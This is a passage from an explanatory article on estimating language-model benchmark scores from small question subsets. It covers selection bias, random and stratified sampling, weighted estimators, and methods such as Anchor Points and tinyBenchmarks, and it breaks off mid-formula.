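# Estimating system performance from a few measurement sites: sampling bias and representativeness

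## Sparse and full-coverage measurement

Evaluators often measure a system at a few chosen points and report the result as if it described the whole. For example, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method) might have 10,000 questions. Its maintainers have run twenty language models on all of them and picked 100 questions on which those models scored about as well as they did on the full set. When a new model comes out, someone runs it on the 100 questions and it gets 82 right. The score of 82% appears in the announcement, though nobody has tested the model on the other 9,900 questions.

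*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this arrangement as a static subset, in which every model is tested on the same items. The evaluator chooses them in advance so that performance on them comes close to performance on the full benchmark. How far to believe the 82% depends on what the reader takes it to describe, and four terms help to specify that. A *site* is one place where a measurement can happen: a test question, a programming task, a tooth surface, a stretch of genome. *Full coverage* means measurement at every site in a defined population of sites, here all 10,000 questions. A *sparse suite* is a small subset of sites, here the 100, whose result is used in place of full coverage. The *target population* is the whole set of sites or uses that the score ought to describe. The target population causes the most trouble, because one reader may take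 the 82% to describe the 10,000 questions and another may take it to describe the work they want to give the model.

The main reason for cutting is money. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index built from nine evaluations. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task on the latest version of that index at its highest effort setting, and $0.98 at low effort. At the higher price 10,000 tasks would cost about $100,000 and 100 tasks about $1,000. (The index includes long working tasks, so a benchmark made only of short questions would come out cheaper.)

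Agent benchmarks, on which a model works through many steps to finish each task, are also expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports, using prices retrieved in June 2026, that one pass over the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model, and one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. A team pays again each time it tests a change to a prompt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a much lower median, $163 for a SWE-bench Verified run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with tasks costing from $0.08 to $32 each. The two figures probably do not conflict, because the $163 most likely paid for a sparse version of the benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists that leaderboard's version as a 50-problem "Mini" costing $4 to $1,600 per run, which is exactly 50 times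 those task prices.

Time is also short, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes testers who get far less of it before a model's release than they used to. The expensive benchmarks are also hard to shrink. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, ordinary question sets can be reduced by a factor of 100 to 200 with model rankings nearly intact, but agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

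### Two gaps

The 82% can be wrong in two ways. It can differ from the score the model would have got on all 10,000 questions, and the size of that difference is the *estimation gap*. The score on all 10,000 can also differ from how well the model does in real use.

Suppose 8,000 of the questions test general knowledge and 2,000 test coding, and the new model would get 90% of the knowledge questions and 50% of the coding questions right. Its full-coverage score is 82%. If the sparse suite keeps the same proportions, with 80 knowledge questions and 20 coding questions, it should also give about 82%, and the estimation gap is close to zero. Now suppose a company adopts the model for staff whose requests are 80% coding and 20% general knowledge. Even if their requests are as hard as the benchmark's questions, the model succeeds on 58% of them. The announced score is 24 points too high for this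 company, and running all 10,000 questions would not have reduced that error.

Choosing better subsets therefore does not narrow the gap between the full set and real use. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues design methods for picking subsets. They acknowledge that they assume the full set captures what the user wants, and that they expect any bias in it to pass into the subset.

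Changing which evaluations make up the full set can change the result substantially, as happened when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026. It dropped three evaluations, added two, upgraded three more, and moved most of the weight to private test material. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure understates the gap, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. IT之家 gives 32 points as the best score among models with released weights, against 58 for the leader. It attributes the change to the new version measuring something different, rather than to the open models getting worse overnight, which seems right. Complete runs of the old and new indexes both count as full coverage, but we can't tell from either which index is closer to what users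 would find.

### Random error and selection bias

If the evaluator draws the 100 questions at random, the estimation gap is random error. For a model whose full-coverage score is 82%, about 19 draws in 20 will give a score within 7.5 points of that figure. With 400 questions, the same band narrows to under 4 points. Adding sites shrinks the error at a rate that can be calculated exactly from sampling theory.

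Suppose instead that a curator picks the questions and prefers those with short, clear-cut answers, on which the model scores 88%. A hundred such questions will give an estimate around 88%, and four hundred will give one closer to 88%. Because of this selection bias, adding questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward the model's score on the full set until the short-answer questions run out and the curator has to include the others.

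*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tested detectors, programs that try to recognise machine-written text, on growing subsets of a benchmark. The estimated accuracies fluctuated in small subsets and steadied as the subsets grew. For several detectors, however, accuracy on the subset was slightly higher than on the full benchmark, which the study attributes to the particular texts in the subset. Estimates that have levelled off are good evidence that little random error remains, but not that they have settled at the correct value.

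In a *probability sample*, every site has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, since an evaluator can give a rare topic ten times the usual chance and correct for it when calculating the estimate. *Purposive selection* means choosing sites, by judgement or by an algorithm, because they seem informative or typical. A purposive set may well give a better estimate than a probability sample of the same size if the judgement behind it is good. But some questions would never have been selected this way, and the evaluator can't tell from the answers to the chosen questions how the model would have done on them.

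Most well-known short benchmarks are purposive. BIG-bench Lite keeps 24 tasks out of the more than 200 in BIG-bench, a large collaborative test collection, and its makers offered it as "a canonical measure of model performance". HELM Lite is the short version of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, and Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, explain nearly every cut they made:

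- They kept 5 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 5 of the 162 tasks in the legal benchmark LegalBench, "for efficiency".
- They capped each scenario at 1,000 instances and ran one random seed where the original had used three, accepting more variance in single results.
- They dropped an information-retrieval test because it was very expensive, and tests of robustness because those had tracked accuracy well in the earlier results.

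These reasons are sensible, but only the last rests on evidence that the dropped material was redundant. The five MMLU subjects are abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy, and one would have to check whether results on them are representative of the other 52. HELM Lite also added medicine, law and translation, so it is not purely a subset. Procaccia and colleagues found that their algorithms could choose smaller sets that met their criteria for preserving the models' rankings better than either hand-made set did.

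HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, but evaluators still pick subsets by hand. The current index from Artificial Analysis includes a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam and a 40-question hard subset of the science benchmark CritPt v2. SWE-bench Lite is weighted towards easier problems. Such subsets have their own uses, but a score on the 40 hard questions should not be taken as an estimate for the whole of CritPt v2.

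### Two meanings of "representative"

Makers of sparse suites often call them representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about that word in 1979 and 1980, and found that some authors used it without any support. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) build on that work in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* and distinguish two conflicting meanings. A representative sample can *cover* the population by including something from every relevant part of it, which they nickname Noah's Ark, or *reflect* the population by including every part in its true proportion, like a scale model.

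The example below compares two samples from a mathematics benchmark of 10,000 questions. The even sample takes 25 questions from each topic, and the proportional sample follows the benchmark's mix of topics.

| Topic | Questions in benchmark | Model's accuracy | Even sample | Proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7,000 | 96% | 25 | 70 |
| Geometry | 2,000 | 80% | 25 | 20 |
| Statistics | 900 | 60% | 25 | 9 |
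| Topology | 100 | 20% | 25 | 1 |
| Overall score | 10,000 | 88.8% | 64% | about 89% |

The even sample covers the benchmark very well but misses the overall score by almost 25 points. The proportional sample gets the overall score right but includes only one topology question. An evaluator who knows the true proportions can correct the even sample's estimate by weighting the four topic scores by 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, which recovers the overall score of 88.8%. The evaluator can find a finished benchmark's proportions by counting its questions, but the proportions in real use are often unknown, and then this correction isn't possible.

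Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tried both kinds of sample on census records, fitting a model that predicts income for people in California. A proportional sample of one fifth of the training records gave almost the same prediction error as the full records (0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample that favoured unusual people to improve coverage gave a higher error (0.8321), but its predictions depended less on whether a person was White or Native American, with the measure of that disparity falling from 0.240 to 0.164. Neither sample was better on both measures. The researchers used these samples to train a model, not to test one, so the result applies to benchmarks only by analogy.

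Most dataset builders seem to aim for coverage. In the same authors' survey of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to matching proportions. An average over a dataset built for coverage is an average over the categories its builders chose, so readers can't assume it matches the average over any real-world population.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) reduced its test of cognitive abilities in language models to a "representative" subset meant to preserve the full set's coverage of source datasets and distribution of difficulty. Models' scores on the subset correlated with their scores on the full set at 0.87. However, the builders searched for a subset that made this correlation high, so 0.87 is closer to a best case than to a forecast for a new model.

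### Five uses of a score

Whether a correlation of 0.87 is high enough depends on how the score will be used. People use sparse suites for at least five purposes: to estimate an absolute score, rank systems, track change over time, decide whether a system clears a threshold, and detect a rare event.

Suppose three models have full-coverage scores of 60, 70 and 80, and a sparse suite gives them 68, 78 and 88. The ranking and correlation are perfect, but every score is 8 points too high. If the pass mark is 75, the middle model passes when it should fail. A sparse suite can also give accurate scores but the wrong ranking, as when two models with full-coverage scores of 70 and 71 get 71 and 70. HELM Lite's headline number is useful only for ranking. It is a mean win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model beats another model, and Liang and colleagues point out that it is meaningful only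 relative to the set of models compared.

Shi and colleagues are therefore right to report several results for EarlyEval, which saves money by stopping an agent's run once its outcome looks certain. They report both the change in success rates and the agreement between rankings, since neither can be inferred from the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the method shifted each agent's success rate by 1.1 points on average, and its ranking of 16 agents had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the true ranking.

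Changes over time are easier to estimate if the error stays constant, since a constant error of 8 points cancels when one subtracts last year's score from this year's. The error will change if developers use the 100 questions to tune their models, because scores on those questions will rise while scores on the other 9,900 stay the same.

All of this can change a threshold decision when a score is near the pass mark. Hospitals face such decisions too. Cal Hospital Compare, an example that Procaccia and colleagues use, selects hospitals for a patient-safety honour roll using 12 measures picked by hand from hundreds. A threshold may also apply to consistency, which a single run cannot show. A firm that wants an agent to handle customers' bookings needs it to succeed every time, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a case in which success fell from 60% on one run to 25%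 when measured for consistency over eight runs.

A small suite does worst on rare events. If 10 of the 10,000 questions draw a dangerous answer from the model, a random 100 will miss all ten about nine times in ten, and the overall score will barely change whether or not the sample includes one. An evaluator looking for such answers does better to pick the 100 questions that seem most likely to produce them. That set may well reveal the fault, but its failure rate is useless as an estimate of how often the model fails in general.

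## What sampling theory guarantees

For any system, an evaluator who draws sites at random can calculate how far the estimate is likely to be from the system's true performance. The guarantee comes from the random draw, so it doesn't require assuming that the chosen sites are typical or that a new system resembles older ones.

### Random draws

Let N be the number of sites in the full set, n the number the evaluator measures, and f = n/N the share measured. If every subset of size n has the same chance of selection, the subset's mean equals the full-coverage mean on average over repeated draws. The typical distance between the two is the standard error:

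standard error = S × √((1 − f) / n)

Here S is the standard deviation of the values across all N sites. For right-or-wrong questions, S is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share the model gets right. S is largest, at 0.5, when p is 50%, so for 100 questions out of 10,000 the standard error is at most 0.5 × √(0.99/100), or about 5 percentage points. For roughly 19 random samples in 20, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true share.

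The term 1 − f is the finite-population factor, and it hardly matters until the evaluator measures a large share of the sites. A random 100 questions give nearly the same precision for a benchmark of 10,000 as for one of a million. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, though, a random 250 have a standard error of 2.2 points at 50% accuracy, where the formula without the factor would give 3.2. At 500 out of 500 the standard error is zero. (A second full run could still give another score, since a model's answers vary from run to run.)

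The chances of selection can also differ between sites, provided the evaluator knows them. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use as their baseline for AI evaluations, divides each measured value y by the chance π that its site had of selection:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the measured sites

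The even sample from the mathematics benchmark has 25 questions per topic. Each arithmetic question had a 25 in 7,000 chance of being chosen, so it represents 280 questions. Each geometry question represents 80, each statistics question 36 and each topology question 4. The model answered 24 arithmetic, 20 geometry, 15 statistics and 5 topology questions correctly. The weighted total is 6,720 + 1,600 + 540 + 20 = 8,880 out of 10,000, the same result as weighting the topic scores by their shares of the benchmark.

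The estimator is unbiased because a site with value y contributes y/π to the estimated total with probability π, and so contributes y on average. A site that had no chance of being sampled always contributes zero, and no weighting of the other sites can correct for its absence.

### Active testing and large weights

The evaluator can also change each item's chance of being selected as results come in. *Active Testing* (2021) proposes this for test sets that are expensive to label. The evaluator uses a second model, called a surrogate, to guess which items the system under test will do badly on, and gives those items a higher chance of being selected next.

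A plain average of items drawn this way is biased, normally towards a worse score, because the draw favours failures. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the formula, written here for n items out of N:

estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ Vₘ ℓₘ

Vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

The loss ℓₘ is 1 if the model gets the m-th item wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and qₘ is the probability of choosing that item at the m-th draw. When all the remaining items are equally likely to be drawn, the weight V is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary mean. At the first of 100 draws from 10,000 items, an item that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under equal chances gets a weight of 0.11, and one that is a tenth as likely gets 9.9.

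The draw has to stay random, which *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) makes a condition for LURE. If an evaluator takes only the items with the highest surrogate scores, the others have no chance of being selected, and reweighting no longer removes the bias.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a uniform random draw is unbiased too, so the only possible advantage of active testing is lower variance. Drawing each item in proportion to its true loss would certainly lower the variance, but nobody knows the losses before testing, and inaccurate predictions from a surrogate model can make the variance much higher.

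Suppose a surrogate marks 1,000 of 10,000 questions as hard and 9,000 as easy. The evaluator trusts these labels and draws 99 hard questions and one easy one. The model actually fails on 40% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones, so its true error rate is 8.5%. The single easy question represents all 9,000, so the estimate is near 4% if the model gets it right, which happens 95% of the time, and about 94% if the model gets it wrong. The estimator is unbiased because these estimates average to 8.5% over many draws, but no single draw gives an estimate close to 8.5%. The standard error is about 20 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 100 questions.

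An evaluator can guard against this by giving every item a minimum probability of being drawn, which caps the weights. Fewer draws then go to items where the surrogate predicts failures.

### Meng's identity

When nobody controlled the chances of selection, there is no standard error to calculate. However, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses a few lines of algebra to derive an expression for the error that is exact for any subset, no matter how it was chosen.

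Write Rⱼ = 1 if the evaluator measured site j and Rⱼ = 0 if not, and write Yⱼ for the value at site j. Take every average over all N sites. The average of R is f. The average of R × Y is the sum of the measured values divided by N, so dividing it by f gives the mean of the measured sites. The error of that mean is therefore

error = avg(RY)/f − avg(Y) = (avg(RY) − avg(R) × avg(Y)) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives

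error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y. The *selection correlation* ρ is the correlation, across all sites, between being selected and the value measured there. It is positive if the chosen questions are ones the model tends to get right.

If a model gets 5,000 of 10,000 questions right and a curator selects 100 of the 10,000 for a suite, then σ is 0.5 and √(0.99/0.01) is 9.95. A selection correlation of 0.02 therefore produces an error of 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. The suite contains 60 questions the model gets right and 40 it gets wrong, which means the curator selected 1.2% of the questions the model can answer and 0.8% of those it can't.

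A correlation of 0.02 is about a fifth of the highest value possible in this example, 0.1005, which would require the model to answer all 100 questions correctly. Under random selection the correlation is typically about 1/√(N − 1), here 0.01, and the identity then gives the standard error of 5 points. A correlation of 0.02 gives an error twice as large, so the suite is about as accurate as 25 questions drawn at random.

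A bigger suite does not reduce the bias if the curator goes on picking three answerable questions for every two unanswerable ones. Growing the suite from 100 questions to 400 lowers √((1 − f)/f) from 9.95 to 4.90, which would roughly halve the error if ρ stayed at 0.02. But with the same selection habit, ρ rises to 0.041 and the error is still 10 points.

Selection bias also grows relative to random error as the full set gets larger. Suppose the benchmark has a million questions and the suite has 10,000, with ρ still at 0.02. The error is again 10 points, but a random draw of that size would have a standard error of only half a point. An interval calculated as if the draw had been random would therefore miss the true value by a wide margin. In a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that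 correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the same identity to vaccination surveys.

An evaluator cannot calculate ρ from the suite alone, because every site in it has R = 1. If they could, they could subtract the error and get the full-coverage score without measuring the other sites. An evaluator with complete results for older models can calculate ρ for each of them. But ρ depends on the model as well as the suite, so a suite with ρ = 0 for twenty older models can still have ρ = 0.02 for the next one.

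### The Italian census and Neyman's reply

Statisticians argued about chosen samples long before there were benchmarks. In the 1920s, the Italian statistical office planned to destroy the household sheets from the 1921 census to make room for a new census. Corrado Gini and his colleague Galvani had to decide which sheets to keep for future research. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) and *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (Langel and Tillé, 2011) both describe what Gini and Galvani did.

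Gini and Galvani kept all the sheets from 29 of Italy's 214 districts, about 15% of the data. They chose the districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics, called controls, came as close as possible to the national averages. The controls matched well, but when they compared the sample with the country on other characteristics, many averages matched poorly. Distributions, such as how widely a characteristic varied around its average, matched even less well, including for the controls. Part of the reason may be that, as the statistician Frank Yates later explained, choosing units to balance a sample tends to favor those close to the average, so the sample varies less than the population.

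Gini and Galvani reported these failures themselves and doubted whether "a generally representative sample" could have any precise meaning. Neyman replied that one could still define a representative *method* as a method of sampling and estimation that gives an interval around the estimate and, in repeated use, keeps the share of intervals that miss the true value below a preset limit, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this definition, but the Italian method does so only if, among other conditions, the characteristic of interest is linearly related to the controls, and researchers can't check those conditions without measuring the rest of the population. When Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the seven controls, for the Italian districts, he found that the relationship was far from linear.

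Neyman accepted that purposive selection sometimes gives excellent results, but attributed these to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". He also objected to the size of the units, because the sample covered millions of people but consisted of only 29 units. He compared this to staking £100 on a single even bet, whereas a gambler who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than £15 or £20.

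HELM Lite has the same weakness because it uses only 5 of the 57 MMLU subjects. If the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across subjects were 15 points, even a random choice of five subjects would leave a standard error of about 6.4 points on the average over subjects, no matter how many questions each subject contained. Spreading the same number of questions over all 57 subjects would remove that part of the error.

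Neyman recommended stratified random sampling, in which the researcher divides the population into groups called strata and draws at random within each. He had persuaded a Polish institute to study the country's workers this way, with 1,621 small districts drawn from 113 strata. He also worked out the best way to divide a fixed number of draws among strata, which is in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Tchuprow had found the same rule a decade earlier, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field. For the 1,000 hard and 9,000 easy questions above, the rule gives 80 draws to the easy group and 20 to the hard one, twice as many as the hard group's share of the population would give it. The standard error is then 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 100 and 20 for the evaluator who relied on the surrogate.

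*Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023) recounts that most national statistical offices followed Neyman for their major surveys, though purposive samples remained common elsewhere. Galvani himself wrote in 1951 that a purposive sample isn't representative for characteristics that weren't used to select it. Langel and Tillé describe modern balanced sampling, which combines the two approaches by selecting at random while keeping the sample's totals for the control variables close to the known population totals. An evaluator could do the same by requiring a random suite to match the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty.

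Many algorithms that build sparse suites are closer to the original Italian version. Their controls are the full scores of the *source models*, which have already run on every question, and they choose a subset that matches those scores. The *target model*, which will run only on the subset, corresponds to a characteristic that Gini and Galvani did not use as a control. How well the subset works for the target model depends on how well the source models' results predict its results.

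### When a few chosen sites are enough

Scores at a few sites will probably often predict the scores at the others, because models that do well on one coding task usually do well on the next. A handful of underlying abilities may account for most of the differences in scores. If so, a few well-placed measurements are enough to estimate those abilities and, from them, the score at every other site. Engineers use the same idea to reconstruct the temperature over a whole surface from a few thermometers, and they call choosing the positions sparse sensor placement. Filling in a table of scores on the same assumption is called low-rank reconstruction, where the rank is the number of hidden factors.

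Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 tasks scored from 0 to 100, and two hidden factors, knowledge (k) and coding (c), determine every score. The evaluator has learned from source models how strongly each task depends on each factor:

- Task A scores 0.9k + 0.1c.
- Task B scores 0.2k + 0.8c.
- The average over the whole benchmark is 0.6k + 0.4c.

A new model scores 77 on task A and 56 on task B. Solving two equations with two unknowns gives k = 80 and c = 50, so the full-coverage score for all 10,000 tasks is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. In general, the estimate is 0.57 × A + 0.43 × B, so a one-point error in either measurement changes it by about half a point.

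The position of the sites matters a great deal. Suppose task C replaces task B. Its score is 0.88k + 0.12c, which makes it almost a copy of task A, and the new model scores 76.4 on it. With perfect measurements the equations still give 68, but the estimate is now 15 × C − 14 × A. If the measured score on task C is one point too high, the inferred coding ability jumps from 50 to 95 and the estimated score from 68 to 83. The calculation has to get the coding factor from the tiny difference between two nearly identical tasks, and any noise will swamp that difference. A good placement algorithm therefore selects tasks that depend on the factors in different ways.

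Right-or-wrong questions are noisy measurements, which limits how much the choice of sites can improve an estimate. If the evaluator replaced tasks A and B with 50 right-or-wrong questions of each type, and the model had a 77% chance of success on the first type and 56% on the second, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 4.6 for 100 questions chosen at random. Choosing sites by factor greatly reduces the number of measurements needed only if the factors predict individual answers quite closely.

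The more serious problem is a factor that cannot be detected in the source models' results. Suppose 40% of the benchmark's tasks involve long documents. The source models all handled these equally well, so their results show no sign of a separate ability, but the new model loses 30 points on each. Its full-coverage score is therefore 68 − 12 = 56. Tasks A and B happen to use short documents, so the model still scores 77 and 56 on them, and the estimate is still 68, which is 12 points too high. Checking a third short task would not reveal the error. One that depends equally on knowledge and coding should score 65, and it does, so all the measurements fit the two-factor model perfectly. A random sample of 100 tasks would have included about 40 with long documents.

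*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, relies on correlations of this kind. It uses source models' results to calculate how success on each question correlates with success on the others, then repeatedly tests the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the overall score. The paper reports estimates within one percentage point using 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. To support the underlying assumption, it shows strong blocks of correlated questions in four benchmarks, measured across five language models. Five models are too few to establish much, because with right-or-wrong marking they can produce only 30 patterns of results in which the models disagree, so many questions will look closely related by chance.

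Huang and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased, but in a weaker sense than in random sampling. A random draw gives an unbiased estimate for any model, while their proof assumes that the target model's scores come from the same distribution as the source models' scores. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for a model unlike the earlier ones. As a safeguard, the method groups models by their behaviour on other benchmarks, uses only source models from the target's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. This should catch a model that is unusual in general, but it will miss the trouble with long documents unless the other benchmarks also contain long documents.

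### The difference estimator

An evaluator can use predictions from source models without having to trust them. The difference estimator, which survey statisticians used long before machine-learning researchers reintroduced it as *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the average prediction over all the sites and then corrects it with a random sample. If gᵢ is the prediction for site i, then

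estimate = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ over all sites + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ over the sampled sites

The second term is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average prediction error, so the correction removes any bias in the predictions, on average over possible samples.

For the model that struggles with long documents, the two-factor predictions average 68 over all 10,000 tasks. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random, on which the predictions average 70 and the model scores 59. The predictions were 11 points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 68 − 11 = 57, one point from the true 56. The sample mean alone would have given 59, which is too high partly because the sampled tasks were slightly easier than the benchmark as a whole. The evaluator can tell this because the predictions average 70 on the sample but 68 on the whole benchmark, and the estimator corrects for that two-point difference.

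The standard error now depends on how much the prediction errors vary from task to task, rather than on how much the scores vary, as it does for the plain mean. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the prediction errors one of 15, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.5. A plain random sample would need about 270 tasks to do as well. The gain on a real benchmark depends on how well the source models' results predict the target's.

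Predictions unrelated to the scores make the estimate less precise. If they had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would rise to 3.2 points. The generalised regression estimator deals with this by multiplying the adjustment for easy or hard samples by a slope fitted to the data. Kawano and colleagues explain that a slope of 1 gives the difference estimator, a slope of 0 gives Horvitz-Thompson, and unrelated predictions push the slope towards 0.

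Medical statisticians and economists call the same construction augmented inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is a site's chance of being measured. Weighting by its inverse is the Horvitz-Thompson step, and the predictions are the augmentation. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) describes this for a random labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one. The estimator averages the predictions over both samples and adds the mean prediction error from the labelled sample. The original prediction-powered estimator is a special case that averages the predictions over only the unlabelled sample, which can waste information when the predictions are good.

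For any fixed prediction rule, the estimator is unbiased, and the choice of rule affects only its precision. If the predictions are instead fitted to the sampled answers, they will be more accurate on those answers than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample, fitting the predictions on one part and measuring their errors on the other.

The correction also needs a sample with known chances of selection. If the evaluator had measured the prediction errors only on short tasks like A and B, the average error would have been zero, and the estimate would have stayed at 68. Kawano and colleagues likewise point out that if a sample of user ratings is selected with bias and nobody accounts for it, the prediction errors in the sample are biased as well.

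## Complete benchmark records cut down to a subset

When a curator or an algorithm has chosen the questions, the evaluator has no standard error to rely on but can check the choice against complete benchmark records. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, holds the results of hundreds of models on every question of several benchmarks. A researcher can take such a record, keep only 100 questions, estimate each model's score from those answers, and compare the estimate with its actual score on the full benchmark. Nobody has to run a model again, so the researcher can test thousands of different subsets.

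The researcher first divides the models into source models, which are used to choose the questions, and target models, which are used only to test the chosen subset. If the same models were used for both, the result would be close to a best case, as it was for AwarenessBench.

The comparison gives the exact estimation gap, but only for the questions and models in the record, and it does not measure the gap between the full benchmark and real use. If the researcher splits the models at random, the target models resemble the source models about as closely as they ever will, so a good result may not hold for a model released a year later.

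### Anchor Points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) measured how much benchmark questions overlap, using six tasks from GLUE, an older collection of short language exercises such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. It recorded the probability that each of 87 combinations of model and prompt gave to the correct answer to each question. Two to seven underlying factors were enough to reproduce a task's full table of probabilities with an average error of 0.08 to 0.10. Sparse sensor placement depends on this low-rank structure.

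Their method for choosing questions has five steps:

1. Run the source models on every question and record their confidence in the correct answer. Convert each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation of these values across the source models. The distance between the two questions is 1 minus the correlation.
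3. Choose a fixed number of questions, the anchor points, so that the distances from all the other questions to their nearest anchor add up to as little as possible. This is a standard clustering problem called k-medoids.
4. Give each anchor a weight equal to the share of the benchmark's questions in its cluster.
5. Run the new model on the anchors alone, and take the weighted average of its confidence in the correct answers.

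Suppose three anchors stand for 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 questions, and a new model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to their correct answers. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

That number is meant for ranking models. Correlation ignores difficulty, so a hard question can have an easy one as its anchor if the same models do relatively well on both. The true average might be well below 0.74, although a better model should still get a higher number. Vivek and colleagues offer a second version for estimating actual performance. It fits a line from each anchor to every question in its cluster and uses these lines to predict the new model's answer to each question.

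In the main test, they chose 10 source models at random, ranked the other 77, and repeated this 100 times. They measured success with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that a subset ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Averaged over the six tasks and over subsets of 1 to 30 questions, tau was 0.61 for the weighted anchors, 0.57 for the version with fitted lines, and 0.53 for random questions. This means the weighted anchors ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and random questions about 76%.

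With 10 anchors, the fitted lines predicted about 80% of the target models' individual answers correctly. A much simpler method asks the new model 10 random questions, finds the source model with the most similar answers, and uses that model's answers as predictions for the remaining questions. It was right 79% of the time, which suggests that the gain comes more from models being alike than from choosing the questions carefully.

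Vivek and colleagues report that the benefit levelled off as the number of anchors approached 100, and that large anchor sets could do worse than random ones. In one task, they also found a small group of unusual questions that the anchors predicted badly, whatever the size of the set or the random seed. They say they aim to give developers a signal from fewer questions during development, not to replace full benchmarks.

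### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

Anchor Points needs the models' confidence in each answer, so it suits multiple-choice tasks better than open-ended ones. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a response matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each model. Each cell contains 1 if the model answered correctly, 0 if it didn't, or a value in between for partial credit.

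Polo and colleagues tried clustering questions with similar rows in this table, so that a model that gets the question chosen from a cluster right will probably get the others right too. They were wary of this method because patterns of success can change as models improve, and distances between rows become unreliable when each row has hundreds of entries.

They preferred to compress each row first with item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT and GRE. It assumes that the chance of model *l* answering question *i* correctly is

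P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · θₗ + βᵢ))

Here θₗ is a list of the model's abilities, αᵢ describes how much the question depends on each ability, and βᵢ makes the question harder or easier for every model. With a single ability, if a question has α = 1.5 and β = 1, a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance. Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out answers.

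The few values of α and β estimated from the source models' answers replace the long row for each question. The K-means algorithm then groups the questions into, say, 100 clusters, and the question nearest the centre of each cluster goes into the suite. That question's weight is again the cluster's share of the benchmark.

When a new model has answered the 100 questions, there are two ways to estimate its full score. One is the weighted average of its answers. The other keeps α and β fixed, finds the abilities θ that best explain the 100 answers, and uses the formula to fill in a probability of success for every question that the model has not seen. The average of the real answers and the filled-in probabilities is the second estimate. The final estimator blends the two:

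estimate = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × filled-in estimate

λ = b² / (v/n + b²)

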